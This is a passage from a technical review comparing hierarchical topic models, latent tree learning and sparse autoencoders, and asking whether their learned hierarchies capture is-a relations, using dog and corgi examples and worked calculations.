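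Nobody knows the tree's shape beforehand, so the model needs a probability for every possible shape. It gets one from a rule about customers choosing tables in a restaurant. Here the customers are documents and the tables are branches. When the $n$th document arrives at a node, it chooses a branch with probabilities

$$P(\text{existing branch } i) = \frac{n_i}{\gamma + n - 1}, \qquad P(\text{new branch}) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + n - 1},$$

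where $n_i$ is the number of documents already on branch $i$ and $\gamma$, the concentration, sets how readily new branches appear.

Suppose ten documents have passed through the root, with 5, 3 and 2 of them on its three branches, and $\gamma = 1$. The eleventh document joins these branches with probabilities 5/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and starts a new one with probability 1/11. If it joins the largest branch, its next branch is drawn the same way, counting only the five documents already there. If those five split 3 and 2, it joins the existing branches with probabilities 3/6 and 2/6, and starts a new one with probability 1/6. In a tree with three levels, the eleventh document has about a 30% chance of starting a new branch somewhere along its path.

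Popular branches therefore attract more documents, and new branches become rarer as the collection grows. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule alone would produce an average of 2.9 branches at the root for 10 documents and 6.9 for 536. The words in the documents can raise or lower the number.

The full story has four steps:

1. Give every node a topic, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution over the vocabulary.
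2. Draw a path for each document with the branching rule.
3. Draw the shares of the document's words that come from each level of its path.
4. For each word, pick a level according to those shares, then pick a word from the topic at that level.

Blei and colleagues learn a tree from real documents using Gibbs sampling, which starts from a guess and repeatedly redraws one part of it while holding the rest fixed. The algorithm alternates between redrawing a document's path and redrawing the level of each word.

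Suppose an article about corgis currently takes 50% of its words from the root, 30% from a second-level topic and 20% from a third-level one. The word "breed" makes up 0.01% of the root topic, 2% of the second-level topic and 1% of the third. Multiplying each share by the word's frequency in that topic gives 0.00005, 0.006 and 0.002, so the sampler puts "breed" on the second level with about 75% probability. Each choice slightly changes the topics, which affects the next choice.

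General words move towards the root because every document's path includes the root topic. That topic has to supply a good part of every document, so it fills up with words that are useful across all of them. A second-level topic supplies words only to the documents on its branch, and the topics below it supply words to fewer still.

On 536 abstracts from a computer science journal, this produced 25 topics. The root held words like "the" and "of". The second level separated databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third divided networking into verification and queuing. Blei and colleagues also generated ten artificial collections from known trees and recovered the trees with only two errors. One error occurred because, with so little data, the wrong tree had a higher probability than the true one. They caution that the topics were probably very different from one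 another, which made the trees easier to find.

The order from general to specific is also partly built in. The model of the journal abstracts had a tree limited to three levels and a prior that favoured many words in the upper topics and fewer in the lower ones. These settings are sensible for browsing a collection, but they mean that the broad topics at the top don't come from the data alone.

### Edges between topics

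The model first draws each topic without reference to its parent, so a child topic's words need not be related in meaning to those of the topics above it. A child and its parent are connected only through the documents that use both.

In hLDA, every document assigned to a child topic is also assigned to its parent. An edge therefore has the containment and direction of an is-a link, but it connects sets of documents instead of kinds. Articles about corgis might fall under a topic about dogs in a collection of pet magazines, but under a topic about the British royal family in a collection of newspapers.

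Even in a branch about dogs, the parent topic would contain the words that the dog articles share, perhaps "dog", "owner", "leash" and "vet", rather than represent the concept "dog". In this tree, "leash" has the same relation to "corgi" as "dog" does, so the edge between the topics isn't an is-a link, though a reader might take it for one if "dog" headed the parent topic's list and "corgi" headed the child's.

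Blei and colleagues state that internal nodes in hLDA "are not summaries of their children". A parent's most likely words differ from those of its children, because a word that the parent supplies doesn't need to come from the children as well. Neither "corgi" nor "poodle" should therefore be prominent in a node above the corgi and poodle topics. In hierarchical clustering, which merges similar items step by step, a parent's words are instead a blend of its children's.

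A tree learned this way can be far from a taxonomy. In the computer science tree, "the" and "of" are at the root because every abstract uses them, so the link between the root and a topic such as networking is not a "kind of" relation. Researchers often delete such function words before fitting LDA. If they were deleted before fitting hLDA, other common words such as "method" or "result" would presumably take their place.

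### More than one path

Restricting each document to a single path works poorly when a document covers more than one subject. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an article about an injured athlete, which contains words about both sport and medicine. If these are separate branches, hLDA can't use both. It has to put medicine under sport, put sport under medicine, or create a combined topic. Since other documents are about only one of the two, medical words end up in several parts of the tree, and each copy of the topic is estimated from only some of the relevant text.

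The usual limit of three levels makes this worse, because each document then has only three topics for everything it covers, and one of them goes to function words. Deeper trees would help, but the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth.

The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process lets every word follow its own path. All documents share one tree of topics, but each document has its own branch probabilities, which vary around the shared ones. Most words in the athlete article could follow the sport branch, while some follow the medicine branch. Paisley and colleagues fitted the model to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million from Wikipedia.

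Li and McCallum's pachinko allocation also drops the tree. It uses a directed acyclic graph, so a topic can have several parents. To produce a word, the model starts at the root and repeatedly picks a child at random until it reaches a word. In their example, a collection covers cooking, health, insurance and drugs. One higher node leads to cooking and health, and another leads to health, insurance and drugs, because documents tend to discuss these subjects together.

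In the version they tested, only the lower topics produce words, and the higher topics are recurring mixtures of lower ones. When they fitted it to research abstracts, all the higher topics they displayed shared one child made of common words such as "paper", "approach" and "present". hLDA instead puts such common vocabulary at the top of the tree, above every other topic. The words are equally general in both cases, so the direction of an edge depends on how the model produces text and doesn't show which concept is broader.

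*Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation* (Mimno, Li and McCallum, 2007) combines the two approaches by letting every node in the graph produce words. Its motivating example is machine learning, which is a field of its own but is also used in computer vision and language processing. In a tree, either vision and language would both have to be children of machine learning, or machine learning's vocabulary would be scattered over three topics. The paper's graph avoids this because the two fields can share machine learning as a lower-level topic.

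On 5,000 medical abstracts from 11 journals, the model's higher topics carried about five times as much information about which journal an abstract came from as hLDA's did (up to 1.37 against 0.26). The model also predicted unseen abstracts slightly better. Its topics clearly follow the journals' subject areas better, but a subject area is a looser grouping than a kind. For example, placing one machine learning topic beneath both vision and language is useful for describing documents, although machine learning isn't a kind of either.

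### Repeated siblings and parents that copy their children

The tree also depends on settings unrelated to its subject. Mimno and colleagues found that hLDA's tree for the medical abstracts changed greatly with $\eta$, the prior setting that controls how many words each topic favours. At 0.1, hLDA produced about 10 second-level topics and 100 below them. At 0.01, a value more typical of topic models, it produced about 15 and more than 300. A lower $\eta$ makes topics narrower, so a new document fits existing topics less easily and is more likely to start a new branch.

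Most recent models use neural networks, which can handle much larger document collections. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, describe three common faults in the hierarchies these models produce. Some child topics are unrelated to their parent, as when a topic about armies has children containing "game music" and "school". Others repeat their parent, as when both cover image segmentation at the same level of detail. Some siblings are nearly identical to each other.

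They trace these faults to two design choices. First, neural models usually represent each topic as a point in space and link topics whose points are close. Most child topics can then cluster around a few parents and become similar to one another. Second, many models reconstruct documents from only the lowest-level topics and define each higher topic as a weighted mixture of them. Unlike in hLDA, a parent is then a blend of its children and has no vocabulary of its own.

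Their model, TraCo, addresses the crowding by treating the links as a transport problem. Each child topic sends an equal amount of weight to the level above, each parent receives a set share, and the total distance is kept as small as possible. With four child topics and two parents with equal shares, the first parent can receive only half the weight even if all four children are closest to it, so the other half goes to the second. Training then pulls each child towards the parent it is linked to. This spreads the children out, but a real hierarchy needn't be so balanced, since a collection might contain a dozen topics about dogs and one about herons.

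To stop parent and child topics from repeating each other, TraCo reconstructs each document separately from every level. At each level, it adds the top words of the neighbouring levels to the reconstruction, so the topics at that level don't have to supply them. If the level above already has "dog", including the word in a corgi topic improves the reconstruction little, and the topic can instead give more weight to words that distinguish corgis.

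On a collection of machine learning papers, TraCo's sibling diversity (where 1 means that siblings share no top words) was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the best earlier model. On Wikipedia articles, removing the transport step reduced it from 0.96 to 0.45. The separation between parent and child is less surprising, since the free words are meant to produce it. The links between parent and child look weaker. Wu and colleagues measure whether words from the two topics occur together more than chance predicts, with zero meaning chance level. TraCo scored 0.077 on the machine learning papers, which was the best result, and −0.021 on *New York Times* articles.

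Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Topic Taxonomy Discovery in the Box Embedding Space*, object to inferring parents from distance at all. Distance is symmetric, so it can't show which of two topics is broader. Their model, BoxTM, represents each topic and word as a box (a rectangle in many dimensions) whose volume stands for how broad it is. Ideally, the corgi box lies inside the dog box. For each child, BoxTM chooses the parent with the highest value of

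$$\frac{\text{volume of the overlap}}{\text{volume of the parent}}.$$

This score is asymmetric, but it doesn't directly test whether the parent box contains the child box. Suppose a corgi box of volume 1 lies entirely inside a dog box of volume 4. The dog box scores 0.25 as the parent, while a rival box of volume 2 that covers only 60% of the corgi box scores 0.30. Dividing by the child's volume instead of the parent's would give the dog box 1 and the rival 0.6. Other parts of the training reward overlap and make parents larger than their children, so this may rarely matter in practice.

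BoxTM also positions its boxes using word counts, training the overlap between two words' boxes to match how often one word appears given the other. One box inside another can represent an is-a relation, but training on co-occurrence can produce the same nesting without one. If "leash" nearly always appears near "dog", the leash box should end up mostly inside the dog box, even though a leash is not a kind of dog.

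BoxTM builds its upper levels by clustering the lower topics. Lu and colleagues want to prevent top-level topics from collapsing into meaningless common words, whereas Blei and colleagues had presented a top-level topic of such words as a success of their model. Both views make sense, because a topic of function words reasonably describes how documents are generated but is useless as the top of a taxonomy.

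On *New York Times* articles, BoxTM scored 0.177 for coherence between parents and children, compared with 0.111 for the best earlier model. Replacing the boxes with points lowered the score to 0.158, and keeping the boxes but dropping the clustering lowered it to 0.139. But a version without boxes or clustering still scored 0.153, so most of the gain over earlier models must come from other parts of the design. BoxTM also did best overall when ten graduate students were asked to pick out the topic that didn't belong to a document. That test checks whether topics describe documents, not whether the links between topics are right.

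Another geometric approach starts from word vectors in hyperbolic space, where distances grow exponentially towards the edge, much as the number of nodes grows down a tree. *HyHTM* (Shahid, Anand and colleagues, 2023) uses this space to keep words such as "helicopter" and "satellite" apart when an intermediate word like "space shuttle" would draw them together in ordinary space. To find a topic's children, the method takes the topic's documents, gives extra weight to words near the topic's own words, and looks for topics again. The user still sets the number of children per node and the maximum depth.

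The depth of the tree can change a topic's parent. Lu and colleagues ran BoxTM on scientific abstracts with different depths and followed a topic about Galerkin methods, a technique for solving differential equations. BoxTM placed the topic under numerical analysis when the tree had three levels, but connected it to physics, where the technique is widely used, when the tree had five. Both placements are reasonable, but only the first could be an is-a link. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the depth remains an open problem.

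### Growing the tree one document at a time

*CobwebTM* (Singaravadivelan, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) builds a topic tree without fixing its depth or the number of topics in advance. It turns each document into a vector with a pretrained language model and adds the vectors to the tree one by one. Every node stores the mean and variance of the document vectors beneath it. At each node on the way down, the algorithm can place the new document in an existing child, create a new child, merge two children, or replace a child with that child's own children.

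It picks the option that gives the highest category utility,

$$\sum_{c} P(c \mid p)\,\big[U(p) - U(c)\big],$$

where $P(c \mid p)$ is the share of the parent's documents in child $c$, and $U$ measures how spread out a node's vectors are. In one dimension, $U$ is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant. If a parent has a variance of 4 and its two children each have a variance of 1, the utility is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 = 0.69$. If the children have a variance of 3, it is only 0.14. The tree therefore grows a new level where this produces noticeably tighter groups.

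The algorithm finds topic words only afterwards, by looking for unusually frequent words in the documents under a node. A parent here does summarise its children, because it contains all of their documents. On 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of forum posts, CobwebTM scored 0.141 for coherence between parents and children, against 0.091 for the best version of BERTopic, which clusters document vectors and then merges the clusters into a tree. The paper's text reports that CobwebTM scored best on all three collections, but its table shows BERTopic slightly ahead on AG News, at 0.031 against 0.027.

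BoxTM scored 0.055 and TraCo −0.038 on the same forum posts. In their own papers, they scored 0.159 and 0.037 on versions of this collection. The studies prepared the text differently and used different settings, and these choices evidently matter as much as the choice of model. CobwebTM's tree can also change with the order in which documents arrive.

| | Can a topic have several parents? | Where a parent's words come from | What the user sets in advance |
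|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA | No | Words shared by the documents below it | Priors, and usually three levels |
| Hierarchical pachinko allocation | Yes | Words shared by the documents that use it | Number of topics at each level |
| TraCo | No, in effect | Words that the neighbouring levels lack | Number of levels and of topics at each |
| BoxTM | No | A cluster of lower topics, then adjusted | Maximum depth and number of lowest topics |
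| CobwebTM | No | Distinctive words of all documents below it | Nothing for the tree itself |

### When is a hidden tree recoverable?

A different tree might explain the documents as well as the fitted topic tree does. For latent tree models, which are simpler, researchers can prove when the data determine the tree. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) studies trees in which some nodes are variables we can measure and the rest are hidden. Once the values of a variable's neighbours are known, the rest of the tree adds no information about that variable.

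Suppose we measure how much each document is about corgis, poodles, herons and gulls. The corgi and poodle variables depend on one hidden variable, which we might call dog, and the heron and gull variables depend on another, which we might call bird. Each measured variable has a correlation of 0.8 with its parent, and the two parents have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. If all the variables follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the correlation between any two is the product of the correlations along the path connecting them. Siblings then have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and measured variables with different parents have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

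There are three ways to divide the four into two pairs. For each, multiply the two correlations:

| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Corgi with poodle, heron with gull | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Corgi with heron, poodle with gull | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Corgi with gull, poodle with heron | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.10 |

The largest product identifies the true siblings, using only things we can measure. The test works even if some variables are much noisier than others, because all three products contain each of the four links to a parent once ($0.8^4 = 0.41$), and a weak link lowers them all by the same factor. The two wrong pairings also contain the link between the parents twice, which multiplies their products by $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

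Biologists use groups of four in the same way to reconstruct evolutionary trees from living species. But 100 variables form almost four million groups of four, and when the correlations are estimated from limited data, different groups can imply contradictory trees. CLGrouping, the main algorithm of Choi and colleagues, first links the measured variables into a tree that keeps close ones together, then looks for hidden parents only within small neighbourhoods. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (2016), which applies the method to genes, explains that testing for siblings across all the variables is slow and lets errors build up.

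If a hidden tree produced the data, CLGrouping recovers it given enough samples, provided that every hidden variable has at least three neighbours and no two linked variables are either independent or perfectly dependent. If dog and bird in the example had a correlation of 1, all three products would be 0.41, and the test would group all four into one family.

The first condition rules out many levels of an ordinary taxonomy. WordNet places "canine" between "carnivore" and "dog". If dogs are the only canines in the data, a hidden canine variable has only two neighbours. Two links with correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 then produce the same correlation as one direct link of 0.4, so the canine variable can't be detected with any amount of data. For the same reason, the example can't contain a separate animal variable above dog and bird unless animal has a third neighbour.

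The links also have no direction. The correlations show that corgi and poodle belong together, but they would be the same whether the top of the tree were dog, bird or a point between them. A taxonomy needs a root, and choosing one requires other information.

### Dog breeds are not independent

The example assumed that corgi and poodle are independent once we know about dog. This assumption suits the hierarchies that Choi and colleagues use to motivate their work, in which a hidden variable for "office" explains why desks, monitors and computer mice appear in the same pictures. Finding a desk makes an office more likely, which in turn makes a monitor more likely. But this hierarchy links objects to the place where they are found, so a desk is not a kind of office in the way that a corgi is a kind of dog.

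Breeds, by contrast, are not independent given dog. Suppose each picture shows at most one animal, 4% of pictures show a dog, and a quarter of the dogs are corgis and a fifth are poodles. If breeds were independent given dog, 5% of dog pictures would show both a corgi and a poodle, and the correlation between the two across all pictures would be about 0.22. Because no picture shows both, the correlation is actually about −0.01.

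This defeats the four-leaf test completely. For two labels that never occur together, with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the correlation is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The correlation between two mutually exclusive labels depends only on how common each label is. Four labels can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of two correlations. If corgi, poodle, heron and gull all exclude one another, these three products are exactly equal, whatever the true families are. A method therefore can't recover the hierarchy from the labels alone. It needs something the siblings share, such as fur in the pictures or the word "leash" in the text.

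Documents avoid this problem because an article about dogs may mention several breeds. "Corgi" and "poodle" are then positively correlated, so a model can group them. But it groups them because writers discuss them together, and writers also discuss corgis with leashes, so the model can group those too.

A hidden variable could represent exclusive breeds correctly if it had one state per breed and another for "no dog", but the breeds would then be values of a single node rather than nodes of the tree. This would also break another assumption behind the proof, that all variables, hidden and measured, take the same set of values. Choi and colleagues need this assumption because a hidden variable with enough states can reproduce any pattern. For ten yes-or-no measurements, 1,024 states are enough, and the data then provide no evidence about the tree.

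hLDA does make siblings exclusive, since each document takes only one branch at every node, but it does so for whole documents. An article comparing corgis with poodles can't draw on a separate topic for each. The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process and pachinko allocation allow that article to use both topics, and in doing so give up the exclusion between siblings.

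## Are sparse dictionaries topic models under another name?

A topic model accounts for a document's words as a sum of topics, much as an SAE accounts for an activation vector as a sum of atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines a topic model for vectors and shows that, under three assumptions, finding the model's most probable explanation of a vector means minimizing the SAE loss. One of the assumptions is that topics vary independently, but a parent topic and its child don't. An older method avoids this problem by placing the atoms of a sparse dictionary on a tree.

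### A topic model for vectors

In LDA, each word of a document comes from one topic. Girrbach and Akata keep this idea but replace the words with small vectors. Their continuous topic model describes how an embedding, a single vector that represents a whole document or image, could arise:

1. Draw the document's topic shares $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean $\rho$.
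3. For each contribution, pick a topic according to the shares. Then draw a direction close to that topic's own direction, and a strength from a gamma distribution, which gives only positive numbers.
4. Add up the contributions and some random noise.

If an article is 70% about dogs and 30% about competitions, about 70% of its contributions point roughly along the dog direction. The average embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions, as the average word counts in LDA are a weighted sum of the topics' word probabilities. The model also needs the strengths, which have no counterpart in LDA, because vectors, unlike proportions, can have any length.

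### From topics to the L1 loss

The derivation makes three assumptions:

- **Many tiny contributions.** The number of contributions grows without limit while each one shrinks, so that their total stays finite. A constant $\kappa$, the product of $\rho$ and the gamma distribution's shape setting, stays fixed.
- **One direction per topic.** All contributions from a topic point exactly the same way.
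- **Independence across topics.** Once the shares are fixed, the total strength of one topic carries no information about the total strength of another.

Let $s$ be the total strength of all topics together. If $\kappa$ is large, each topic's part of that total is close to its share, so topic $k$ has strength $f_k = s\,\theta_k$. The embedding is then

$$x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + \text{noise},$$

where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the topic directions. This is the decoder of an SAE without its offset, with topics as atoms and their strengths as latents.

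To find the most probable $s$ and $\theta$ for a given embedding, minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}f\|_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\beta$ is the gamma distribution's rate (a higher rate means weaker contributions), and the $\alpha_k$ are the Dirichlet distribution's parameters. Girrbach and Akata set $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1, which removes both logarithms. Since the shares add up to 1, $s$ is the sum of the $f_k$, which is the L1 penalty. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss from the start of the report, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. A stronger penalty therefore suits noisier embeddings and weaker topic contributions.

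An SAE doesn't search for this minimum on every input. Its encoder learns to estimate the answer in one step.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation treats $\kappa$ as large in one step and sets it to 1 in another. This matters because the strengths would be a poor guide to the shares with $\kappa = 1$. In a document that is half about dogs and half about competitions, dogs would then supply less than 10% or more than 90% of the total strength about 41% of the time. With $\kappa = 100$, they would supply between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

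Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 also makes all mixes of topics equally likely before a document is observed, including mixes of thousands of topics. With a dictionary of 3,072 latents, the size Girrbach and Akata use in their main comparison, the largest topic's share of a document drawn from this prior would average only 0.28%. Real documents rarely cover so many topics. The SAE's code is sparse because the single most probable explanation sets many strengths to exactly zero, even though typical documents drawn from the model have no zero strengths.

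These problems don't affect the L1 loss, because it also follows from a simpler model without topic shares, in which each latent's strength is drawn independently from an exponential distribution. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) instead derives SAEs from representations that pair a word with its role in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. Such a pair isn't a topic in any ordinary sense. We therefore can't tell from the form of the loss whether a latent stands for a theme, a kind of animal or a grammatical role.

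For TopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a hard limit on the number of active topics and keep the other two. Finding the best set of topics exactly would mean searching a vast number of combinations, so they interpret the TopK encoder as approximating that search.

Independence is the assumption that matters most for a hierarchy. A corgi is always a dog, so a document can't contain the corgi concept without the dog concept. But when every mix of topics is equally likely, a document with 20% corgi and no dog is as probable as one with 20% of each. The model can't represent that one topic requires another.

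It therefore favors absorption. The merged corgi atom from the earlier L1 calculation reconstructs a corgi perfectly with less total strength than separate atoms, so it is the more probable explanation. On this view, absorbing dog into corgi is the correct inference under a false assumption about how concepts occur. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that the assumption limits their derivation to SAEs with independent latents. They suggest that Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs relax it and could lead to hierarchical topic models, but leave that derivation to future work.

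### How good are the topics?

Girrbach and Akata also built a working topic model, SAE-TM. They train an SAE on document embeddings, then learn a distribution over words for each latent by finding which words appear in the documents where it fires. Finally, they cluster latents with similar words into as many topics as the user wants, without retraining the SAE.

The evaluation compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on five text collections. In the intruder test, a language model sees five words from one topic and one from another, and picks out the odd one. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The language model also rated each topic's coherence from 0 to 100.

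| Number of topics | Intruder found, SAE-TM | Intruder found, best rival | Coherence, SAE-TM | Coherence, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% | 71.2 | 59.6 |

These are clear gains, but some may come from the clustering step, which groups latents by the similarity of their words. Both tests measure something close to that similarity. On images, SAE-TM again had the most coherent topics, though with 50 topics its lead in the intruder test was tiny (42.6% against 42.3%).

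Another test measured how well the topics fit the documents. The language model rated a topic as relevant in only 38% of the cases where SAE-TM had marked it as active, compared with 29% for the best rival.

### Latents as words

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, treat each latent as a word instead of a topic. They count how often each latent fires strongly in a document and run standard topic models on those counts, so each topic is a distribution over latents. They used a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and learned 50 or 100 topics per collection. When a language model judged which topics best described a document, one of their models ranked first in 14 of 16 comparisons.

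*Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) takes a similar approach with SAEs trained on document embeddings. LDA on the latents matched the known categories of forum posts with an F1 score of 0.68, against 0.37 for LDA on words and 0.58 for the best neural model. On Reuters news stories, however, LDA on words scored slightly higher than LDA on the latents, at 0.34 against 0.32.

The SAEs that gave the best topics weren't the ones with the most readable latents. Joh and Yu had one language model write a label for each latent and another predict from the label alone which documents would activate it. When they raised the number of active latents from 8 to 32 in a dictionary of 2,048 for the forum posts, the share of latents with reliable labels fell from 35% to 14%, while the F1 score for categories rose from 0.56 to 0.66. If each latent were a theme in its own right, we might expect the two measures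 to improve together.

Good topics can also hide absorption. If the dog latent doesn't fire on corgis, a topic can give weight to both the dog latent and the corgi latent, so an article about corgis still counts as an article about dogs. This helps sort documents, but topic scores therefore can't show whether the dog latent fires correctly.

### Themes or handles?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes rather than directions for steering a model, and that single latents may be poorly suited to controlling it. They cite other researchers' failures to steer models with SAEs, but did not test steering themselves.

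Their topic model doesn't support this conclusion. In it, a document's vector is a sum of topic directions, so adding more of the dog direction gives the vector of a document that is more about dogs. Whether a language model would then write about dogs depends on its later layers, which the topic model doesn't describe.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2-9B. For each topic, they added up the atoms of its latents, weighted by their importance to the topic, and steered the model's writing with the sum. They generated several steered and unsteered texts, and a language model picked the one that best matched the topic. It picked a steered text in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 50% expected by chance.

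However, steering made the text less natural. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the unsteered model, rose from about 6.2 without steering to between 7.5 and 8.9 at a steering strength of 30, and to between 11 and 20 at a strength of 50. About 80% of the wins came from strengths of 30 or more. Vectors built from all of a topic's latents worked better than those built from its top one, five or ten. This fits the weaker claim that single latents are poor controls, but contradicts the claim that themes can't be used for steering. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) also steers towards topics, and adds a check for latents that are too broad or poorly matched to the topic.

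### A penalty shaped like a tree

Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues replaced the assumption of independence sixteen years before SAE-TM, in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010). They arrange the atoms on a tree and use a penalty to encourage each atom to be active only if all its ancestors are. Gated SAEs enforce this rule directly.

Each node $j$ has a group $g(j)$, which contains the node and all its descendants. The penalty is

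$$\Omega(f) = \sum_j \omega_j\,\|f_{g(j)}\|,$$

where $f_{g(j)}$ lists the strengths in the group and $\omega_j$ is a weight. If no node has children, each group contains a single atom, and with unit weights the penalty is just L1.

With dog as the parent of corgi, the groups are {dog, corgi} and {corgi}. Suppose first that the penalty counted the groups with an active member. An active corgi atom would count towards both groups, so the penalty would be 2 whether or not the dog atom was active.

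The actual penalty uses the size of each group, usually its Euclidean length, which is $\sqrt{f_{\text{dog}}^2 + f_{\text{corgi}}^2}$ for the first group. The table compares three ways to reconstruct the corgi vector $d + c$ exactly, using atoms of length 1 and unit weights. In the middle row, the corgi atom has absorbed 31% of the dog direction.

| Code | Dog strength | Corgi strength | Flat L1 | Tree, Euclidean length | Tree, largest entry |
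|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate atoms | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Partly merged | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| Fully merged | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Flat L1 is lowest for the fully merged code. The tree penalty counts the corgi atom's strength twice, so it is lower for separate atoms (2.41) than for full merging (2.83), which removes the incentive for hard absorption. But when each group is measured by its Euclidean length, the partly merged code has an even lower penalty, so some soft absorption remains. Measuring each group by its largest entry, as Jenatton and colleagues did for their topic tree, gives separate atoms the lowest penalty here. If the dog part of the vector were stronger than the corgi part, some soft absorption would lower this penalty too.

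These penalties also depend on the corgi atom being below the dog atom. If the tree had a free place beside dog, a merged corgi atom there would be outside the dog group, so its penalty would be only 1.41, not counting any groups above both atoms. That is exactly 1 less than the penalty for the separate code with corgi below dog. The penalty therefore discourages merging only if the tree has no room for merged atoms higher up, or if something else keeps the child below its parent.

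### The tree on text

Jenatton and colleagues applied the method to word counts. They required all strengths and atom entries to be non-negative and each atom's entries to add up to 1, so that each atom could serve as a topic. Bach, Mairal and colleagues explain in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2013) that this gives a topic mixture much like LDA's, but fitted by minimizing squared error instead of maximizing the probability of the words. As in hLDA, general topics move to the top because a document that uses a topic should also use every topic above it.

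Requiring non-negative strengths can break the tree rule. Suppose a vector is $0.5d + c$ and the corgi atom points along $d + c$. An exact reconstruction would need strengths of 1.41 for the corgi atom and −0.5 for the dog atom. Since negative strengths aren't allowed, the dog atom stays at zero while the corgi atom is active. Jenatton and colleagues note that this can happen in their text experiments.

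In one of these experiments, Jenatton and colleagues learned a tree of 13 topics from 1,714 papers presented at NIPS, a machine learning conference. The root contained common function words, and the topics below it covered areas such as neuroscience, optimization and learning theory. The tree resembles the one Blei and colleagues found in computer science abstracts, but Jenatton and colleagues left a direct comparison with Blei's model to future work.

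One experiment compared flat and tree-structured sparse dictionaries with flat LDA on 1,425 posts from two newsgroups, one about atheism and one about religion. A classifier used each post's topic strengths to predict its newsgroup. The sparse dictionaries beat LDA, but the tree-structured dictionary did no better than the flat one. A classifier that used all 13,312 words directly was more accurate than any of them, at 90.9%. The tree made the topics easier to browse, but there is no sign that it captured more about the posts.

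On images, the tree did help. When 90% of the pixels in small image patches were missing, the tree-structured dictionary reconstructed them with about 9% less squared error than a flat one of the same kind. With half the pixels missing, the gain was about 4%.

Jenatton and colleagues chose the shape of every tree beforehand. For the newsgroups, they used only binary trees, in which each topic above the lowest level has two children. A dog topic would have room for corgis and poodles but not for beagles. The atoms adapt to whatever tree they are given, so the resulting tree isn't evidence that the documents have that hierarchy. Jenatton and colleagues note that their method can't choose the tree or the dictionary size automatically, as some Bayesian models can.

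### The same sums, different data

Topic models and sparse dictionaries both describe data as sums of parts from a shared collection, with a prior or penalty that keeps most parts out of each sum. They differ in the kind of data they describe and in where any tree comes from.

| | Hierarchical topic models | Tree-structured sparse coding on text | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Usually a document's word counts | A document's word frequencies | Usually the activation vector of one token |
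| Parts | Word distributions | Word distributions | Directions with positive and negative entries |
| Typical number of parts | Tens to hundreds | 13 in the NIPS tree | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| What limits the parts in use | A prior, often with one path per document | The tree penalty | An L1 penalty or a limit on active latents |
| Source of the tree | Inferred in hLDA, within a chosen depth | Chosen beforehand | Usually none, but some designs learn or impose one |

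Negative entries matter for is-a relations because a child can differ from its parent by lacking something. If the dog atom includes some of the direction for pets, an atom for dingoes can subtract it. A topic can only add words, so if the dog topic produces the word "leash", the dingo topic below it can't cancel that word.

Topic shares also have to add up to 100%, so in hLDA an article that takes more of its words from the corgi topic takes fewer from the topics above it. The parent's share therefore tends to fall as the child's rises, which would count as soft absorption in an SAE. This is normal for a topic model, because the parent's share measures how many of the article's words come from it, not how much of the article is about dogs.

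The change from documents to tokens matters most for telling is-a links from mere association. An article about dogs may mention corgis, poodles and leashes, and a single vector for the whole article has to represent them all. An SAE applied to individual tokens can encode "corgi" and "leash" separately, though each token's activations also carry information about the surrounding text. Girrbach and Akata's text results come from whole-document embeddings, where we'd expect latents to behave like themes, so the results provide little evidence about what a dog latent represents on the token "corgi".

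## How do taxonomy-induction methods decide that one term is a kind of another?

Topic models and SAEs both infer a hierarchy from what appears together, so they can easily place "leash" under "dog". Taxonomy induction started from more direct evidence, sentences in which people write that one thing is a kind of another. Such sentences are rare, so researchers added indirect evidence from the contexts in which words appear. More recently, they have asked language models whether one term is a kind of another.

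### Sentences that state the relation

In 1992, Marti Hearst proposed searching text for a few fixed phrasings. For example, "dogs such as corgis and poodles" links dog to corgi and dog to poodle. Unlike co-occurrence counts, the wording also shows which term is broader.

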